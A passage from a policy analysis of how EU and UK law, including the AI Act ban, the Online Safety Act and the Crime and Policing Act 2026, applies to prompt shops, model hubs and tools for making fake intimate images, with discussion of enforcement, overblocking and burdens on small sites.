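Deployers break the ban if they use a system to make the forbidden images, including by getting around its safeguards. But someone who makes fake nudes of a colleague for no professional purpose is not a deployer, so only national criminal law is likely to apply. Like the Take It Down Act, the ban leaves out many edits that put people in bikinis, because they don't reveal intimate parts.

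Companies have little guidance on how to apply it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Those would be the best place to explain what hubs must do.

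### Whether hubs still fall between the two laws

Gorwa and Veale argued in 2024 that EU law did not adequately cover model hubs. The Digital Services Act's main provisions applied only to sites with at least 45 million users, and GitHub claimed only 11 to 12 million in the EU in August 2023. The AI Act, then still a proposal, was aimed at AI developers and users.

They were right about the heaviest duties but understated what smaller hosts must do. They acknowledged that these hosts must enforce their terms proportionately, but the hosts must also act on reports of illegal content and explain removals. They also noted that AI regulators could use EU product-safety powers to order takedowns.

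The 2026 ban narrows the gap indirectly. An advertisement for an undressing app now offers a product that EU law forbids, so it should count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Anyone can report the advertisement to its host, which must act even though it is neither a provider nor a deployer of the app.

Model add-ons are harder to fit into this scheme. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface, so a provider of an undressing add-on might argue that the file alone is not a forbidden system. The ban on supply also applies to the first time a system becomes available in the EU, so it may be unclear whether it covers people who upload copies later. A prompt is even less like an AI system than an add-on is. The amendment adds no duty for a shop offering general jailbreaks unless the shop runs a model itself.

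### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users can encounter content that other users have uploaded, including prompt shops, free prompt libraries and model hubs with a significant number of British users. Ofcom, the regulator, confirmed in November 2024 that the Act also covers sites where people publish custom chatbots for one another.

Since March 2025, these services have had to assess in writing how people might encounter illegal content on them or use them to commit certain serious offences. They must take proportionate steps to reduce those risks and remove illegal content quickly when they learn of it. Ofcom expects less of small, low-risk services but does not exempt them. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a shop the size of PromptBase, £18 million would be much more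 than 10% of revenue.

Some prompts are easier to classify as illegal in Britain because older offences there cover tools. The Online Safety Act's list of serious offences includes supplying articles for use in fraud, and the law defines "articles" to include electronic data. A seller who offers a prompt for writing fake bank letters, knowing it is designed for fraud, may therefore commit an offence before any customer uses it. A general jailbreak would not normally meet that test.

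Ministers could also extend many of the Act's duties to providers of "AI services", according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act could then cover companies that run a chatbot but do not let users share anything with one another.

### Offences covering tools and written guidance

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further than either regulatory system because it makes supplying some tools a crime. Its main provisions on AI images, along with an earlier offence from a different Act, are as follows:

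| Offence | Status |
|---|---|
| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or requesting one | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Not in force as of August 2026 |
| Possessing guidance on creating child abuse images | Not in force as of August 2026 |
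| Running or moderating a site with the intention of facilitating child abuse | Not in force as of August 2026 |

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the first offence into force. Someone in England who offers a reward for a fake nude of a real woman could now commit a crime by making the request.

The second offence carries up to three years in prison. A generator is any "thing" for creating fake intimate images or helping to create them, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines "thing" to include a program, a service and information in electronic form. A prompt is information in electronic form, so the offence can apply to a prompt that the EU's ban on AI systems would not cover. The prosecution must show that a reasonable person would consider the thing to be supplied for that use. A prompt with a title about undressing celebrities would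 probably meet this test, while a general jailbreak sold for fiction probably would not.

A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A host is not guilty if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly on finding out. This protects a free library that nobody has warned, but would do little to help a shop whose staff had tested the prompt and approved its sample pictures. Company directors who agreed to the offence can be guilty too. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police non-statutory guidance on the offence in October.

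The offence of possessing guidance would come closest to punishing text alone. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the existing ban on manuals for abusing children did not cover instructions for making AI images of child abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, found such guides on dark web forums in 2023. It also found a page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. These models were legal even though the images were already illegal.

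A person who runs a site can be imprisoned for up to ten years, but only if they intend to facilitate abuse. According to the factsheet, a service provider who doesn't know about the abuse would not be guilty.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers decide when these three offences take effect, with separate decisions for some provisions in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Only certain parts of the Act came into force in June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains.

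### Fines, investigations and sites that left

In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan's lawyers had already said it would not pay. The following month Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the company behind an undressing site, £50,000 for not checking that visitors were adults. Supplying an undressing tool was not yet a crime, so the fine addressed children's possible exposure to pornography rather than harm to the women in the pictures.

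Some services respond to British rules by blocking British visitors. Civitai did so in July 2025, citing the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act. Ofcom has investigated file-sharing sites over child abuse images. By October 2025, two had begun using software that recognises known images, and four had blocked British visitors instead.

A block reduces British users' access, although anyone with a virtual private network can get around it. It does little for a British woman if someone in another country trains an add-on on her photographs. British users also lose access to the lawful material on the site. Ofcom can reasonably treat a block as ending some breaches of British law, but should not treat it as removing the content.

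The EU has concentrated on much larger platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly because X sold "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. A prompt shop that gave its sellers a similar badge without checking them would mislead customers in the same way.

British rules on child abuse material are still getting stricter. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes regulations now in force that require certain platforms to report such content to the National Crime Agency. In November 2026 Ofcom proposed further measures that cover AI-generated material, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) called what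 appear to be the same measures "new laws", but Ofcom's codes of practice take effect only after going before Parliament.

### Which kind of duty fits prompts best

A duty to remove illegal content costs a site the least to follow and interferes least with legal speech. It works well against an advertisement for an undressing app but does little about a general jailbreak, and it usually starts only after someone has reported the problem. Researchers' searches of FlowGPT and Poe in 2023 show how long obvious items can stay up when nobody inside the company is looking for them.

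Offences aimed at particular tools allow authorities to act before a customer has harmed anyone. They also make it clear which listings a site should remove, because a tool that is illegal to supply becomes illegal content. But these offences work only for tools with a narrow purpose. If Parliament made it a crime to supply any prompt that could help with fraud, the offence would cover a prompt for writing polite business letters.

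A duty to manage risk can address patterns that no single listing reveals, such as one account publishing dozens of similar chatbots in a few hours. Kamachee and colleagues support this approach, concluding that platforms which don't moderate proactively foreseeably make abuse worse. Of the ten families of open video models they compared, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the search results for explicit models on Civitai and an archive of its content. A platform looking for fake pornography could use these results to decide what to inspect first, although they don't show how many people made abusive videos.

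For prompts, the best combination is probably a few narrow offences and a modest risk duty. The duty could require a site to check its most popular items, limit bulk publishing by new accounts and read reports within a fixed time. It should not require the site to predict every use of every prompt.

### Overblocking and the burden on small sites

Critics of these duties worry about overblocking, in which sites remove legal material to avoid trouble. A host risks a fine or a lawsuit if it leaves up an illegal prompt, but usually loses only a sale worth less than a dollar if it deletes a legal one. British law adds to the pressure by requiring a service to treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone has committed an offence. A moderator therefore has to judge the seller's state of mind from a listing, without hearing from the seller.

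After Britain introduced new restrictions on pornography in 2026, platforms removed large amounts of content and tightened their reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026). Performers feared that the law could criminalise consensual material. Prompt shops could react similarly to the offence of supplying image generators, for example by deleting every prompt for artistic nudes, even though the offence concerns images of real people.

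Appeals reduce the harm from wrongful removals, but the EU exempts small platforms from having to offer them. The UK's Online Safety Act requires even a small site to let users complain if it removes their content as illegal. This is fairer to users but adds work for volunteers who run small sites.

Small sites also have to pay for the legal work. The Hamster Forum, a British discussion site for pet owners, announced its closure in March 2025 because of the Online Safety Act, although serious crime was unlikely there. Ofcom could help by publishing a short standard assessment for prompt libraries, with a list of items to remove and a few monthly checks.

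An exemption based only on size would be too lenient. Two people can run an undressing service, and the archive of removed Civitai models kept thousands of files available without a large staff. The EU's compromise is sensible because it spares small firms the trader checks and most of the paperwork but still requires them to act on clear reports. Regulators could restore the identity checks for small shops that sell high-risk items, such as add-ons that depict real people, and keep the exemption for those that sell low-risk items, such as emoji icons.
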